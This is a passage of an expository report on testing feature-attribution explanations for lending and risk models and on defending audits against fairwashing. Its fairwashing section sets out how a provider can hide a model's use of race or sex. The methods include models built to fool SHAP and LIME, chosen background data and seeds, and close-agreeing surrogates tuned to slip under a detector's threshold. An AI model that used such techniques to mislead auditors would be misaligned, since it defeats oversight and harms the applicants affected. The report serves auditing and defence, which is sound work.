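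| Change | Actual drop | Shapley values (50 and 30) | LIME (60 and 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the missed payment | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Remove the debt | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Remove both | 80 | 80 | 100 |

If the tester removes only one feature at a time, LIME has no error and the Shapley values have an average squared error of 100. If all three changes count equally, the Shapley values have the lower error, 67 against 133 for LIME. Attributions of 53.3 and 33.3 would reduce the error to 44, although they add up to more than the applicant's score. Sarpong and Commey give the general formula for the attributions that minimise infidelity under any chosen set of changes. Low infidelity may therefore show only that the method and the test make the same assumptions.

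Shanklin and colleagues find complete circularity of this kind in a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal notices. The procedure names the factors with the largest baseline Shapley values. They construct a test that correlates the drop in the score with the share of the named factors that the tester has replaced. With suitable weights, this test ranks all notices of the same length exactly as the Shapley values do. The notice this procedure produces would therefore always come first, whether or not Shapley values are a good way to choose reasons.

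OpenXAI, a widely used benchmark for explanation methods, adds random noise to features instead of removing them. Its PGI score is the average change in the model's output when the noise affects the top-ranked features, and its PGU score is the average change when it affects the low-ranked ones. If the explanation reflects the model, PGI should be large and PGU should be small.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these scores depend on the amount of noise. Its example model returns 1 if the first feature is above 0 and never uses the second, and the case to explain is (2,2). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves the first feature below 0 about three times in 100,000, so PGI is practically zero whether an explanation names the right feature or the wrong one. With a standard deviation of 2, the first feature falls below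 0 16% of the time and PGI is higher for the explanation that names the right feature, but more of the noisy cases are unlike any in the data. The tester would already need to know where the model changes its answer in order to choose a suitable amount of noise.

Max-sensitivity measures the largest change in the attributions when the input changes slightly. A low value counts as a pass, but the lender that always writes "insufficient income" would get zero, the best possible score, even if its model used other features. A high value is not always a fault, because a model with a sharp threshold treats nearly identical applicants on either side of it differently.

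Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, allow for this by dividing the change in the attributions by the change in the output. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value on data about credit, fraud and other risks, and no version scored best on every measure. Versions that concentrated the attribution on a few features did better on insertion but were more sensitive to small changes. The scores also did not predict how useful people found the explanations.

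### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. The tester averages the attributions over many cases, replaces the top-ranked features with an uninformative value throughout the data, and trains a new model from scratch. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than if the same number of features were removed at random.

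*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) ran this test with five methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. Accuracy, averaged over removals of up to half the features, was between 78.8% and 80.1% on census incomes and between 74.9% and 76.7% on credit-card defaults, depending on the method. Katakam concludes that the methods find comparably important features. That may be right, but the test may also be unable to separate good rankings from poor ones on these data. The original models were 81.5% and 77.4% accurate, so removing features did little harm under any of the rankings, and the results include no random ranking for comparison.

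A more basic problem is that ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the original. Suppose a lender's model uses x₁ and ignores x₂, which always has the same value as x₁. A correct explanation attributes the model's predictions to x₁. When the tester removes x₁ and retrains, the new model uses x₂ and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test. ROAR shows which features carry information that the others cannot replace. This could help a lender decide what data to collect, but it is poor evidence about why the original model refused a particular applicant.

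### Randomising the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of a minimal requirement, that an explanation should depend on the model. Saliency maps are attributions for images, usually displayed as highlighted pixels. In the first test, the researchers replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they compared the original maps with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which those networks could only memorise. If the maps stay the same in either test, they cannot show what the original network learned.

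The plain slope passed the test, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had random weights, but the signs of the attributions were so scrambled that their correlation with the original attributions fell to about zero.

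Later work weakened the case for using the test to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also vary with how the tester draws the random weights.

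Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two more serious objections. The first is that a method that returns pure noise gets an excellent score, because the usual similarity measure depends on how much two maps vary together, and maps of pure noise do not vary together at all.

The second is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. The test can give a method a lower score for doing this correctly. When Binder and colleagues instead tested methods by covering parts of the image, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain slope and Integrated Gradients, though it had ranked below both in the randomisation test.

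Binder and colleagues do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the model. If an explanation stays the same when all the model's weights are randomized, a provider has good reason to reject it, but passing this test shows very little. SHAP and LIME should usually pass because they calculate attributions from the model's outputs. The test is still worth running on the whole process that produces refusal letters. A lender can substitute a randomized model and check whether the letters change, which would expose a process that always gives income as the reason.

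### Synthetic data with a known answer

Another approach is to generate data from a formula, train a model on them and compare the attributions with the formula. Katakam did this with 5,000 cases and 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the supposed right answer, with 1 as a perfect match:

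| Formula behind the data | SHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Squares, products and waves | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Mostly products of two features | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

LIME, whose explanations are linear, did well when the formula was linear and badly otherwise. On the last task, LIME gave 63% of its total attribution to irrelevant features and SHAP gave them 50%. Spreading the attribution evenly over all 20 features would have given them 70%.

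These figures have the same weakness as the simulation by Bank of England staff, because the right answers describe the data, not the trained network. On the two harder tasks, the network fitted its training data perfectly, including random errors in the labels, and it may well have used irrelevant features to do so. Katakam leaves out misclassified cases for this reason, but the network may also use irrelevant features in the cases it classifies correctly.

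The definition of the right answer also favours some methods. Katakam defines a feature's correct importance as its value multiplied by the slope of the formula. For x² + y at (1,1), this makes x twice as important as y, whereas their Shapley values with a baseline of 0 are equal. Katakam's own method, which multiplies each value by a filtered version of the slope, had the highest rank correlation with the correct importances on all three tasks.

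OpenXAI fits a logistic regression and treats its coefficients as the correct explanation for every case. Rawal and colleagues object that an explanation of one person's result should depend on that person. Suppose income has the largest coefficient but an applicant's income is exactly average. On the model's linear scale, the marginal Shapley value of income is zero, which is correct for this applicant, but OpenXAI still ranks income first. The comparisons can also be very coarse. If the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation with two positive numbers in the right order gets a perfect score.

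A provider can avoid these problems by testing the explanation software on a model written by hand. For the model 40a + 20b + 20ab, with an input of (1,1) and a baseline of (0,0), the software should return 50 for a and 30 for b. The test takes minutes and catches a wrong baseline or a mislabelled column. It does not show that the software's estimates are accurate for a network with 100 features.

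### AXE

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to avoid both artificial inputs and supposed right answers. They introduced it in 2025 and applied it to equally good models in a January 2026 workshop paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. AXE measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's decisions. For each case, it works as follows:

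1. Take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Remove all other features from a set of real cases.
3. Find the k cases closest to the one in question on the remaining features, and use the model's decisions on them to predict its decision here.
4. Check whether the prediction is right.

The score is the share of correct predictions over all cases. A score of 1 is perfect, and Rawal and colleagues treat scores near 0.5 as uninformative. In their example, the nearest neighbours of the case at (2,2) on the first feature all have the same output as the case, so an explanation that names that feature scores about 1. The neighbours on the second feature are evenly split, so an explanation that names it scores about 0.5.

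They reject perturbation tests mainly because LIME and SHAP also work by perturbing inputs. Someone can always define an explainer that minimises the error on a given test's perturbations, as with the attributions of 53.3 and 33.3, and it will score best on that test. They also hold that a model's behaviour on cases that never occur should not affect the score. Otherwise, a provider could change the model's answers on those cases to influence both the explanation and its test.

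Rawal and colleagues tested this on ten models of a kind that Slack and colleagues had devised to deceive LIME and SHAP. The models decide by race or sex for real people but respond to decoy features on artificial inputs. Because Rawal and colleagues knew which feature each model used for real people, they could write correct explanations by hand, along with misleading ones that named a decoy. AXE scored the correct explanations higher for all ten models, while PGI failed to do so for three and PGU for seven. For the credit model that targets LIME, AXE gave 1.00 to explanations that named sex and 0.68 to those that named the decoy, whereas PGI gave them 0.03 and 0.15.

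PGI did even worse than this count shows, because the count includes only comparisons between correct explanations and the decoys. For two of the models on which PGI passed, explanations that named another irrelevant feature scored more than ten times as high as the correct ones. In a separate comparison on four OpenXAI datasets, PGI and PGU also gave good scores to an explainer that returned random numbers.

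AXE earned its perfect record on an easy test. Each of the ten models bases its decisions on a single feature, so people who share that feature nearly always get the same decision, and AXE can hardly fail. Both papers come from the team that proposed AXE, and they report the same ten models.

Proxies are a harder case for AXE. If x₂ always equals x₁ and the model uses only x₁, the neighbours are the same on either feature, so AXE gives the same score to an explanation that names x₁ and one that names x₂. If x₁ is a protected attribute, an explanation that names the permitted proxy instead would pass. This is an exception to the 2026 paper's conclusion that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. An auditor could find out which feature the model uses by changing x₁ alone, but AXE excludes such artificial inputs. Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal Shapley values on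 the grounds that one learns what an input does by setting it by hand, and their argument counts against AXE for the same reason.

AXE also depends on who else is in the data. Suppose ten of the lender's applicants have missed a payment, and three of those ten also have a large debt. One other applicant has a large debt only. The lender refuses just the three with both. Suppose also that n is 1 and that everyone with the same value counts as a neighbour. For a refused applicant, an explanation that names the missed payment selects ten neighbours, seven of them approved, so AXE predicts approval and the explanation fails. An explanation that names the debt selects four neighbours, three of them refused, so it passes, even though the refusal depended equally on both facts.

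AXE suits the narrower purpose of checking whether the named features would help someone predict the model's decisions on real cases. An auditor who uses it should also score rival explanations, including one that names each protected attribute, because a score of 0.74 might look respectable until another explanation gets 0.99.

### Tests for language models

Many tests of attributions for language models apply the same ideas to words. Two measures that Shanklin and colleagues analysed in November 2026, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from the ERASER benchmark. The tester deletes the highlighted words to measure comprehensiveness and keeps only those words to measure sufficiency. ERASER also compares the highlighted words with the ones that people marked as evidence. Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey warns that this comparison measures whether an explanation looks plausible to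 people, not whether it matches the model. They consider a test by Bastings and colleagues more informative for debugging. The tester plants a telltale word in the training texts, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether the attributions rank it near the top. The tester can therefore check the attributions against a known fact about the model, but only for the planted word. All these tests were designed for tasks such as classification, where there is one output to explain. For a chatbot's long reply, the tester would first have to choose which part of the text to explain.

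### Matching the test to the claim

Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that one measure ranked highest often came last on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree. A provider should also state the settings of each test and limit its claim to what a pass can support:

| Test | Claim that a pass can support | What remains open |
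|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Replacing the top-ranked features with the stated values lowers the output quickly | The size of the attributions, and the result with other values |
| Insertion or sufficiency | The top-ranked features are enough to produce a similar output | Whether the output depends on them |
| Infidelity | The attributions predict how the output responds to the stated changes | Its response to other changes |
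| Max-sensitivity | Very similar cases get similar attributions | Whether the attributions are right |
| ROAR | The top-ranked features carry information that the others cannot replace | Which features the original model uses |
| Weight randomisation | The explanation depends on the model | Whether it describes the model correctly |
| Synthetic data and a trained model | The model and explainer together recover the pattern in the data | Whether the model or the explainer is at fault if they do not |
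| Hand-written model | The software calculates the intended quantity | How accurate its estimates are for a complex model |
| AXE | The top-ranked features predict the model's decisions on real cases | Whether the model uses those features or others that go with them |

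## Guarding against explanations altered by the party being audited

A lender accused of discrimination benefits from an explanation that makes its model look fair, and it usually runs the software that produces the explanation. Researchers have built models that base their decisions on a protected attribute but whose SHAP and LIME explanations hide this. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) examines fairwashing, the wider practice of using an explanation to make an unfair model look fair.

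### What the provider controls

An explanation depends on the model, the background data, the explainer's settings and any surrogate model the provider uses. The provider may choose all of these, and often also chooses the cases the auditor sees.

In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out that a provider with a confidential model can decide with one model and explain another, switch models for particular applicants, or change the model after the audit. An auditor who receives only explanations cannot tell whether they describe the model that made the decisions. Even if the provider uses one model throughout, an attribution of zero for sex may reflect how that model scores artificial cases rather than real people.

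The choice of background data can have the same effect without any change to the model. If the provider computes marginal Shapley values for a woman's refusal using background data that contain only women, sex gets an attribution of exactly zero however the model uses it, because every replacement value matches her own. An auditor needs to know the background data to interpret that zero.

A provider can also choose the explainer's settings, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood, or run a randomised explainer with 20 seeds and submit the run it prefers. An auditor who sees only one explanation cannot conclude that other reasonable settings would have given a similar one.

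Auditors need to take the same care over how cases are chosen. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) show that a provider can pick a sample of its decisions that passes a fairness check and still looks representative, and that an auditor needs the full dataset to test the sample. Without it, the auditor cannot extend a result from the sample to the provider's other customers.

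### Why a close imitation can hide a gap

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that a provider trains to imitate a complex model and presents as an explanation of it. The usual evidence of its quality is agreement, the share of cases in which both models make the same decision.

Suppose a lender's model decides 1,000 applications, 500 from each of two groups, and approves 300 people in group A (60%) and 200 in group B (40%). A surrogate makes the same decisions except that it approves 50 people in group B whom the model refused. It agrees with the model in 95% of cases, but it approves 50% of group B, so the gap in approval rates appears to be 10 percentage points instead of 20.

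The surrogate can pass a test that the model fails. Lafargue and colleagues describe a common standard that requires the lower approval rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher one. The model's ratio is 0.67 and the surrogate's is 0.83.

Overall agreement cannot reveal this because it doesn't depend on whom the disagreements affect. In this example, each changed decision can move the gap in approval rates by 0.2 percentage points, so 100 changes could remove it. A surrogate with 90% agreement could therefore show equal approval rates.

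Aïvodji and colleagues tested how closely fairer-looking surrogates can imitate unfair models on four public datasets. Using logistic regression surrogates, they found versions that were less than half as unfair as the original model but still agreed with it on more than 92% of cases for census incomes, 96% for bank marketing, 90% for credit-card defaults and 81% for COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. The lower agreement on COMPAS would not alert an auditor, because surrogates trained without any fairness limit agreed with the original only slightly more often.

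Testing such a surrogate on new cases may not expose it. Aïvodji and colleagues fitted surrogates to one group of people, tested them on another, and got similar results. The surrogates also agreed with models they had not been built to imitate. One surrogate, built to imitate a neural network on the census data, agreed with it on 95% of cases and with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. A provider could therefore update its model and keep using the same misleading explanation, and the auditor would see no sudden drop in agreement.

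### Comparing errors by group

Agreement calculated separately for each group exposes the surrogate in the example, because it is 100% for group A and 90% for group B. But a provider could spread the changes more evenly. Each surrogate below agrees with the model on 950 of the 1,000 decisions:

| Surrogate | Approval rates, A and B | Agreement, A and B | Model's approvals repeated, A and B | Model's refusals turned into approvals, A and B |
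|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at equal rates | 59% and 41% | 95% and 95% | 95% and 95% | 5% and 5% |
| 50 extra approvals in B | 60% and 50% | 100% and 90% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 17% |
| 25 extra refusals in A, 25 extra approvals in B | 55% and 45% | 95% and 95% | 92% and 100% | 0% and 8% |

The last surrogate halves the gap even though its agreement is the same in both groups. The auditor can detect this only by checking the direction of the errors, which all count against group A or in favour of group B.

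*Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduces FRAUD-Detect, a detector based on this comparison. It calculates the rates in the last two columns and the matching rates for refusals, then combines the differences between the groups into one divergence score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags fairwashing. The auditor needs the model's past decisions and the ability to run the surrogate, but not access to the model itself.

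The threshold matters because an imperfect surrogate understates the gap even when nobody has altered it. If its error rates are the same in both groups, the two gaps are related by

$$\Delta_{\text{surrogate}}=\Delta_{\text{model}}\,(T-F)$$

where T is the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate repeats and F is the share of its refusals that the surrogate turns into approvals. In the first row, 20 × (0.95 − 0.05) gives 18 points. Real surrogates also rarely make errors at exactly equal rates, so a very low threshold would flag honest ones.

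A threshold set too high, on the other hand, lets manipulated surrogates escape detection. On COMPAS, one model had a gap of 21.4 points between racial groups. With a threshold of 0.2, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues could construct a surrogate that showed no gap and escaped detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that escaped had a gap of 10.7 points, so a provider could still hide half the model's gap. An auditor could choose a threshold by training several surrogates on the same decisions without any fairness limit and measuring their scores, though a high score would still not prove intent.

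Aïvodji and colleagues propose a way to measure the risk of fairwashing. The auditor sets a minimum level of agreement with the model and finds the range of unfairness among all surrogates of a given type that reach it. If the range extends close to zero, a fair-looking surrogate is little evidence of a fair model. In the example, 95% agreement allows gaps from 10 to 30 points, and 98% allows gaps from 16 to 24. The range for short decision trees may be narrower, because they cannot change decisions one person at a time. In their experiments, the range was wider for the census data than for COMPAS, which fits their finding that fairwashing was easier on the census data.

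Both methods require the model's decisions and each person's group. An auditor who has those can calculate the 60% and 40% approval rates directly, without a surrogate. The methods help an auditor judge whether the provider's explanation is reliable, but the approval rates are better evidence about the model's outcomes.

### Explanations that are harder to deceive

Another defence is to change the explainer. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiplied each feature's SHAP value by its LIME value, in the hope that a model built to deceive one method would not fully deceive the other. They tested this on COMPAS with deceptive models of increasing strength, measured by an F1 score from 0 to 1. SHAP began to fail gradually at about 0.45, and LIME failed abruptly between about 0.7 and 0.8. The combined method's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until a strength of about 0.75,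 then declined gradually.

This is a modest gain over LIME alone, and it may not last. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models designed to fool SHAP or LIME separately, not the combination. They also did not test how well the combined method explains ordinary models. Multiplication also causes problems. A feature with a value of −0.3 under both methods gets a positive product. For the lender's applicant, multiplying the Shapley values of 50 and 30 by LIME coefficients of 60 and 40 gives 3,000 and 1,200, which do not add up to the score or any other useful quantity. An auditor would learn more from the two explanations side by side.

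*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids artificial cases by using only recorded decisions. Its method learns a number for each value of each feature, so that adding the numbers for any subset of a person's features gives a good estimate of the decision. To make this work for any subset, the software hides random subsets of features during training. A person's explanation is the list of numbers for their own feature values.

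In ten experiments with deceptive models for credit and reoffending, this method always ranked the hidden protected attribute first in more than 89% of explanations, and in six of the experiments it did so in every explanation. SHAP and LIME almost never ranked it first in more than 5% of explanations. A model that gave race or sex only a small role would be a harder case, as with the tests of AXE by Rawal and colleagues.

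The method measures which features predict the decisions, so it can give a high value to a feature that the model never receives. This helps if the lender does not record race and the auditor can add it from another source. But like AXE, the method cannot show whether the model uses race or a proxy for it.

Auditors without access to a model often train a mimic on its recorded decisions and explain the mimic instead. *Rule of Thumb* repeats an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup and finds two mimics that are both 69% accurate but whose features SHAP ranks differently. Amazon could therefore blame any finding on the choice of mimic. The paper presents its own method as free of this problem. That seems too generous, since the method also fits a model to the decisions, and a provider could dispute its assumption that the effects of features add up.

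### How many explanations an auditor would need

Applicants could also pool their refusal letters and check whether the explanations fit the decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how much data this takes. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule and the region of similar cases where it should hold. The auditor sees a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, and checks each rule against the other cases in its region.

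The number of cases an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. To find 30 cases that test an explanation, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases if the explanation covers one applicant in 100, and about 30 million if it covers one in a million.

Explanations of models with many features tend to cover very few cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple dataset in which any linear explanation of certain cases either misclassifies at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a share of

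$$3^{\,1-d}$$

of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. Real credit data may be easier, and the paper accepts that some explanations of tables with few features can be checked in this way.

The analysis does not cover Shapley values because they do not specify a region or a rule that predicts decisions within it. They are no easier to audit, since a pool of applicants would have no comparable claim to test. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot verify explanations of complex models on their own, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

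*XAudit* (2022) finds that honest explanations substantially reduce the average number of queries needed for other audits, although its worst-case results are pessimistic. It leaves incorrect explanations to future work, so an auditor who distrusts the provider cannot assume the same reduction.

### An audit procedure

An auditor can remove much of the provider's discretion in five steps:

1. Freeze the model. The provider gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the model without revealing it. The auditor then checks that the frozen model reproduces past decisions.
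2. Choose the explanation method, background data and settings, and write them down before seeing any results. For the seed, each side can contribute a random number, as in ExpProof, so that neither controls the draw.
3. Draw the cases from the full record of decisions, and compare that record with letters collected from applicants.
4. Calculate approval rates by group, and check whether the stated reasons predict decisions on real cases.
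5. Run the model on cases that differ only in the protected attribute, then inspect its inputs, code and training data.

The outside letters in the third step matter because the provider also controls the record. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) examines audits that compare a provider's answers with independently collected data. It finds that an auditor without a good idea of how the two sources should match has to rely on the provider's answers and has no defence against fairwashing.

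An auditor who distrusts the provider also needs evidence beyond direct queries. Changing only an applicant's sex is a good test if the provider is honest, but a dishonest provider's model may treat the altered application differently from a real one. The auditor should therefore compare the model's decisions for real men and women with similar records.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
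|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Which reasons the provider gives | Whether the model used them |
| Recorded decisions and group membership | Gaps in outcomes, and uneven errors in a surrogate | Whether the model uses the protected attribute or a proxy |
| Queries to the frozen model | The effect of changing the attribute in the tested cases | Whether the model treats real cases the same way |
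| Inputs, code and training data | Whether the model receives the attribute, and how the provider trained it | Whether the law permits the differences in outcome |

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call explanations produced after the fact "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. This is a good reason to give little weight to a reassuring explanation. An auditor can still find unfairness by other means, for example by identifying a large gap in approval rates that the lender cannot justify.

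Providers object to this much access because of cost and secrecy. The computing cost is modest. Hwang and colleagues' figures imply about ten seconds per borrower, so explaining 1,000 cases would take under three hours on one graphics processor. Preparing the records and supervising the inspection would probably cost more, so it makes sense to reserve the full procedure for high-stakes systems and serious complaints.

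Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a model can be valuable intellectual property. ExpProof partly addresses it with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the model. The provider commits to a model and proves that each LIME explanation comes from it. For neural networks with two hidden layers of 16 units each, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Larger models would need more time.

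These proofs rule out a switched model or altered software. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not detect a model that the provider has trained so that its explanations look harmless. Detecting this requires someone to examine the model or its training. The provider can reasonably refuse to publish its model, but this is a weak reason to withhold it from an auditor who works on the provider's premises under a duty of confidentiality. If the provider refuses the auditor access, the auditor should report the outcomes by group and state that the explanations remain unverified.

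## Telling an account of the decision from a defence of it

A lender can mislead an applicant just by choosing which true statement to send, without altering the model, the explainer or the records. Suppose it writes to the refused applicant, "We refused your application because you have a large debt."

The sentence could be an account of what caused the refusal. The lender refuses anyone with 50 points or more, and the model gave her 80 but would have given her 40 without the debt. It could also be a justification, which gives good grounds for the refusal, such as that people with large debts default more often. Or it could be a defence, which the lender offers afterwards to get the decision accepted.

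The same sentence can state a cause, give a justification and serve as a defence, but each needs a different check. An auditor can test whether the debt caused the refusal by running the model without it. That test doesn't show whether the debt justified the refusal, which depends on repayment records and on what a lender may fairly hold against a borrower. Whether the sentence is merely a defence depends on why the lender cited the debt and not the missed payment, which was just as necessary to the refusal. The lender may have left out the missed payment for brevity, or because it was the entry the applicant could most easily dispute.

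### Causes and good grounds

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use the philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood to find out whether he has a contagious disease. His wish to know explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

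Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are meant to give motivating reasons but fail to do so. The methods do not give normative reasons either. If an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, a list of attributions does not show that the place is fair. Fairness depends on factors such as the patient's need, the chance of a successful transplant, and whether race played any part. They conclude that people subject to automated decisions need a justification more than an explanation, and that a reliable, justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

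They are right that attributions do not justify anything. But their claim about motivating reasons is too sweeping, because exact Shapley values correctly describe the model's outputs relative to a stated baseline.

Their main analogy is an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and does not ask what moved the judge. They allow an exception for evidence that the judge took a bribe. That exception matters a great deal for automated decisions. A model that refuses people because of their race is like the bribed judge, and an applicant it refuses has a complaint even if an honest decision-maker might have reached the same result. So where some causes are forbidden, a good justification cannot replace an account of what caused the decision.

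### How many decisions a provider could defend

One way to judge a stated reason is to ask what the provider would have written if it had decided the other way. If it could have defended an approval just as easily, its stated reason for the refusal is little evidence of why it refused.

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how often this happens. They used 6,172 usable records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS tool had scored for risk of reoffending. Each record included whether the person reoffended within two years. They kept 4,937 records as a public reference set and used the other 1,235 as test cases, each with a decision to defend.

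They call the statements that a provider offers justifications, though these only have to defend a decision, not give good grounds for it. Each one had to meet three requirements:

- It had to be simple, naming no more than two features in one version of the experiment and three in another.
- It had to be verifiable. The reference records had to show that people with the same values reoffended significantly more or less often than the reference group as a whole.
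- It had to be relevant, so the values had to match the defendant's own and the comparison had to support the decision.

The provider could cite juvenile offences, prior convictions and the current charge, but not age, sex or race. A defendant labelled high risk might learn that people with the same charge and number of prior convictions reoffend more often than defendants in general.

Zhou and Joachims tried to defend four decision systems. The first used the original COMPAS labels. The second sorted defendants by race and labelled the same share high risk as COMPAS had. The third was perfectly accurate because it labelled people by whether they reoffended, and the fourth assigned labels at random.

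With up to two features, the provider could have defended either label in 846 of the 1,235 cases, or 68.5%. In the other 389 cases, the available justifications all pointed the same way, so the results depended on whether the system happened to agree with them:

| Decision system | Cases with justifications only for its decision | Cases with justifications only against it | Share of all decisions it could defend |
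|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMPAS | 284 | 105 | 91% |
| Sorted by race | 243 | 146 | 88% |
| Perfectly accurate | 286 | 103 | 92% |
| Random | 182 | 207 | 83% |

A defendant given a justification that matched public records would have learned almost nothing about which system made the decision. The perfectly accurate system did barely better than COMPAS, and 8% of its correct decisions had no such justification. A decision can therefore be easy to defend even if the way it was made is indefensible, and some correct decisions are hard to defend.

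These justifications name features, as a SHAP explanation does, but they are not SHAP values. The provider produces them from past records without having to run the model, so the 68.5% is not an error rate for SHAP. A provider that computes exact Shapley values with background data fixed in advance has only one set of numbers to report. The result applies to SHAP to the extent that the provider can choose among methods, settings or features after seeing what each would show.

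### Why the search for a justification succeeds

Part of the reason is that the provider can run many statistical tests and show the defendant only one. A test at the 5% level finds a relationship 5% of the time even when none exists. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

The real number here is close to twenty. Six permitted features give 21 combinations of one or two, so the provider has 21 comparisons to try for each defendant. The combinations overlap, so the tests are not independent and 64% is only a rough guide. The defendant can confirm the one comparison in the letter but does not know about the other 20.

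The standard statistical remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each test when there are many. Requiring a significance level of 0.25% for each of 20 independent tests lowers the chance of at least one false finding to just under 5%. Zhou and Joachims left out this correction because a defendant would not know how many tests the provider had run.

A correction would not solve the whole problem, because true findings can also conflict. Suppose 20% of a lender's past borrowers defaulted, but the rate was 35% among those with a large debt and 8% among those who had held the same job for ten years. For an applicant in both groups, the lender can defend a refusal with the 35% or an approval with the 8%. The applicant would need to know the default rate among people with both characteristics, which the lender can leave out.

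Such conflicts may account for many of the 846 cases. Allowing a third feature raised the number of combinations per defendant from 21 to 41, but the number of cases the provider could defend either way rose only to 850. Zhou and Joachims explain that narrower groups contain fewer people, so fewer comparisons are statistically significant.

### What applicants learn by comparing letters

People who pool their letters can look for contradictions, but these can arise even when the lender is honest. Suppose a lender refuses people who have both a large debt and a missed payment, and its letters give only the debt as the reason. If it then approves someone who has a large debt but no missed payment, that approval contradicts the letters, even though each refusal did depend on the debt.

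Zhou and Joachims ran a version of this check on all the test cases. The provider chose one justification per decision, trying to keep contradictions to a minimum, and gave none if it had nothing to support the decision. They then took each justification and calculated what share of the people it fitted had received the same decision. With up to three features, the averages were:

| Decision system | Race left out of the justifications | Race allowed |
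|---|---|---|
| Original COMPAS | 67% | 69% |
| Sorted by race | 62% | 92% |
| Perfectly accurate | 67% | 68% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |

When the justifications left out race, the race-based system produced somewhat more contradictions than COMPAS did. But even for the perfectly accurate system, a third of the people who fitted a typical justification had received the opposite label. Short justifications produce contradictions whether or not the provider is honest. An auditor who saw 62% for an unknown system could not tell whether the cause was dishonesty or short justifications, and Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold.

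The right-hand column is more informative. It shows the results when the auditor writes rival justifications that may mention race and checks whether they fit the decisions better. The figure rises by 30 points for the race-based system and by at most two points for the others. This is an easy test, because the race-based system used only race. Allowing an extra feature also produced more justifications that applied to a single case, which makes the figures harder to compare.

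The comparison requires the decisions, the case records and each person's race, but no explanation from the provider. Zhou and Joachims conclude that a right to an explanation may be of little help in auditing a whole system, and that giving outsiders access to decisions and outcomes would help more.

### Honest methods that disagree

A provider acting in good faith also has to choose which explanation to give, because accepted methods often produce different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They were mostly concerned about differences in the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled a loan refusal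 where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal in one explanation and weighed against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods sometimes disagreed more on German credit data, which have 20 features, while COMPAS has seven. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images when both used the same large regions.

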